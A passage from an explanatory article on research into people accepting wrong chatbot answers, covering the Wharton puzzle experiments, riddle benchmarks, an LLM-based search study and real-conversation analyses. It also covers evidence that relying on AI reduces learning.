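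Shaw and Nave write that the AI's presence "displaced internal reasoning". By the earlier estimate, about 53 of every 80 people who followed a wrong answer in Study 1 would have got the puzzle wrong anyway. Some of them may have skipped reasoning that would have failed, and others may have reasoned badly and then got the same answer from the chatbot. The claim is better supported for the other 27 or so, who could have solved the puzzle without the chatbot, though some of them may have thought through its explanation and been convinced.

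The same finding could also mean that the results apply to more kinds of problem. If CRT puzzles work like other good maths problems, people might respond similarly to wrong answers on ordinary homework or a household budget. This is only a guess, because Attali and Bar-Hillel studied who solves which problems, not who follows bad advice. Researchers could test it by repeating Study 1 with maths problems that have no lure. The chatbot's wrong answers would then rarely match the ones people reach on their own, which would also make it clearer how many errors the chatbot caused.

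### Where current chatbots go wrong

Shaw and Nave had to plant the wrong answers in their experiments. Leading models now rarely fail puzzles like the ones they used, so a person who asks a current chatbot the bat-and-ball question will almost always get the right answer.

Current models still make mistakes on some questions that look easy. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 30 well-known riddles and 30 altered versions with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is simply three days after Friday.

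The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. About nine in ten of their errors on the altered versions involved looking for a trick that wasn't there. The better a model could recite a riddle from memory, the more likely it was to get the altered version wrong. Fascendini and colleagues ran all the models without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. Companies have also released newer models since the study came out in June, so the current error rate may well be lower.

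*BrainBench* (2026), a set of common-sense questions with built-in traps, found similar weaknesses in March. The eight models it tested averaged 76% on questions with a false premise and 40% on questions where a short distance distracts from the need for an object to be present, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash just down the road.

People can easily catch mistakes like these if they read the question. The 100 adults who tried the riddles got 50.5% of the real ones right and 80.5% of the altered ones, the opposite pattern to the models. Suppose someone asks a chatbot what a ball costs if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs exactly $1.00. If the chatbot mistakes this for the famous puzzle and answers 5 cents, the person's correct intuition of 10 cents would expose the error. Shaw's advice to form an answer before asking the AI would work well here. In the Wharton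 experiments, though, the chatbot made the same mistake that people tend to make, which is probably the hardest kind to notice.

These tests can't show how often models make mistakes that are hard to check, because researchers choose questions whose answers they already know. Such mistakes probably make up a growing share of the errors people meet in practice, because as models stop failing at simple sums, more of their remaining errors will involve problems such as an obscure fact, a subtle flaw in a long argument or a misreading of the user's circumstances. This is an inference from how the models have improved, not a measured result.

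#### Fewer errors, but harder to catch

If that is right, the follow rate for wrong answers could rise while people accept far fewer wrong answers overall. The second column below uses invented figures for people asking a much more accurate chatbot 1,000 questions.

| | Wharton chatbot, Study 1 rates | More accurate chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 500 | 20 |
| Share of wrong answers that people follow | 80% | 95% |
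| Wrong answers that people follow | 400 | 19 |

People using the second chatbot look more gullible by the headline measure, but they accept about a twentieth as many errors. They also have less reason to check. With the Wharton chatbot, someone who solved puzzles at the Brain-Only rate could gain one extra correct answer for about every four they checked. If the second chatbot is wrong 2% of the time and a person can correct one in ten of its errors, checking gains them one for every 500 answers. Accepting its answers without checking would usually be reasonable, unless a mistake could have very serious consequences.

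But people who rarely see an error get little practice at spotting one. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who had feedback were much more willing to give up a correct answer when the AI had a perfect record, which suggests another risk. The 19 remaining errors could also do more damage than the 400, depending on what they were about.

### Wrong answers that people had to look up

One experiment did measure whether people accept a wrong answer that they can't check by thinking alone. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked 90 people to choose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business. The better SUV had more cargo space for its length. Some people used an ordinary search engine, and others a search tool built on the language model GPT-3.5. Everyone made five choices and had to search at least once for each.

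On the first four choices, the two groups were about equally accurate (95% with the language model and 92% with ordinary search), and people with the language model took about half as long. The fifth choice involved a Toyota 4Runner, and the model often got its cargo space wrong because it confused the seats-up and seats-down figures. Accuracy on that choice was 47% with the language model and 93% with ordinary search.

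Spatharioti and colleagues also report that, on the fifth choice, the language model gave wrong information to 27 of the 51 people who had it, and all 27 chose the wrong vehicle. The other 24 got accurate information and chose the right one. People therefore followed wrong answers 100% of the time, although with so few people the true rate could be as low as about 87%.

These errors were also more likely than those in the Wharton experiments to replace a correct answer. Nearly everyone using ordinary search chose correctly, so about 46 of every 53 wrong choices made with the language model replaced a correct one. The estimate for Study 1 of the Wharton paper was 27 of every 80. The comparison is imperfect because the SUV group without the language model still had a search engine, while the Brain-Only group had no help.

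The error occurred naturally, although the researchers chose the vehicle because they knew the model struggled with it. To catch it, participants would have had to doubt the figure and search again. People who reworded the question or broke it into smaller ones usually got the right information, but apparently by luck, since nobody who saw a wrong answer went back to check it. Participants earned a flat $4, so they had no financial reason to be careful. They also used a 2023 model, and a current one might not make this mistake.

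In a second experiment, with 120 people and the older GPT-3, Spatharioti and colleagues marked measurements in red when the model had assigned them a low probability. Accuracy on the difficult choice was 26% without marking, 53% with red alone, and 58% when the tool also marked high-probability figures in green. Shaw and Nave recommend cues of this kind, such as confidence scores. The marking worked partly because the researchers had designed the task so that the model would assign a low probability to the wrong figures. A confident error, like those in the Wharton experiments, would have gone unmarked or appeared in green.

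### How people question AI in real conversations

Records of real conversations show how people respond to chatbot answers when no experimenter has chosen the questions or planted wrong answers. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user message that followed, from two collections of conversations that ended in 2025. In about 369,000 pairs, the answer contained a claim or recommendation that the user could have checked and then replied to. Users questioned 28.7% of these answers, either by asking for support ("Are you sure?") or by disputing them.

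The other 71.3% isn't a real-world equivalent of the 80%, because Biswas and Lin didn't assess whether the answers were correct and so didn't measure acceptance of wrong ones. Users who moved on may have been given a good answer, or may have checked it on another website, which the records wouldn't show. But the analysis also leaves out answers that got no reply, including those that people copied before closing the chat. The true rate of scrutiny could therefore be higher or lower than 28.7%. Another language model sorted the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of its "checking" or "disputing" labels.

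The study does show how unevenly people question chatbots. In the 10% of longer conversations with the most questioning, users questioned at least 71% of the answers. That much questioning was more common when people wanted technical help than when they wanted help with writing, perhaps because people can see immediately when code doesn't run.

The records also suggest why some errors are hard to catch. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. The true gap is probably smaller, because a small check found that about a third of the apparent appeals were false positives. Uncertain wording made little difference to what users did next. Relative to moving on, users were about 10% more likely to ask for support and about 4% more likely to dispute the answer when it expressed uncertainty. A general warning such as "this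 may not be accurate" seems to prompt much less checking than a red mark on a particular number, though the two studies are too different to compare directly.

### Whether relying on AI weakens thinking

Shaw and Nave see a risk that AI gradually weakens people's intuition and deliberation through disuse, according to The Next Web. On a call with The Capitol Forum, Nave called the loss of skills "a legitimate concern" and thought it very possible that people would slowly become less able to think deeply. He added that losing a skill isn't always a disaster, since people have already given up washing clothes by hand and finding their way without a GPS.

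The experiments didn't test whether using a chatbot has a lasting effect on how people solve puzzles without one. Each participant did seven puzzles in one session, and nobody came back weeks later to solve more without a chatbot. The solo puzzle in Studies 2 and 3 came at a random point in the same session, so it doesn't measure a lasting change.

The May 2026 study of maths students, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, comes closer. Besides the fall in time spent on word problems, it examined how well students did on a later placement test. The software usually matches questions to a student's ability, which could distort the results, so the researchers used questions it had assigned at random. On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25%, relative to graph problems, over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. A student who previously got 60% right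 would now get about 53%. The estimate is based on 6,698 answers and is imprecise, with a plausible range from 2% to 44%.

On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85% instead. Students using AI during those tests would explain why the two results moved in opposite directions, while a change in the curriculum or the students probably would not.

This isn't evidence that students accepted wrong answers. If they were using AI, it seems to have helped them get more questions right, and the harm came from missing the practice. The Wharton experiments can't detect that kind of harm, because they count a copied correct answer as a success. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* can't show that the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later did badly, because its figures on study time and test results come from different groups of students.

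The high-school maths experiment that Cash and colleagues describe gives stronger evidence of cause and effect because access to AI was assigned at random. Bastani and colleagues ran it with about 1,000 students. Those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better than the others during practice but 17% worse on the later exam.

In both cases, students failed to learn something new rather than losing an ability they already had. As evidence of lost ability, Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies, and report that relying on AI repeatedly can make doctors worse at diagnosis without it. That study was observational, so something other than AI may have contributed to the decline. It also concerned one specialised skill, which a doctor could partly lose without becoming worse at reasoning in general.
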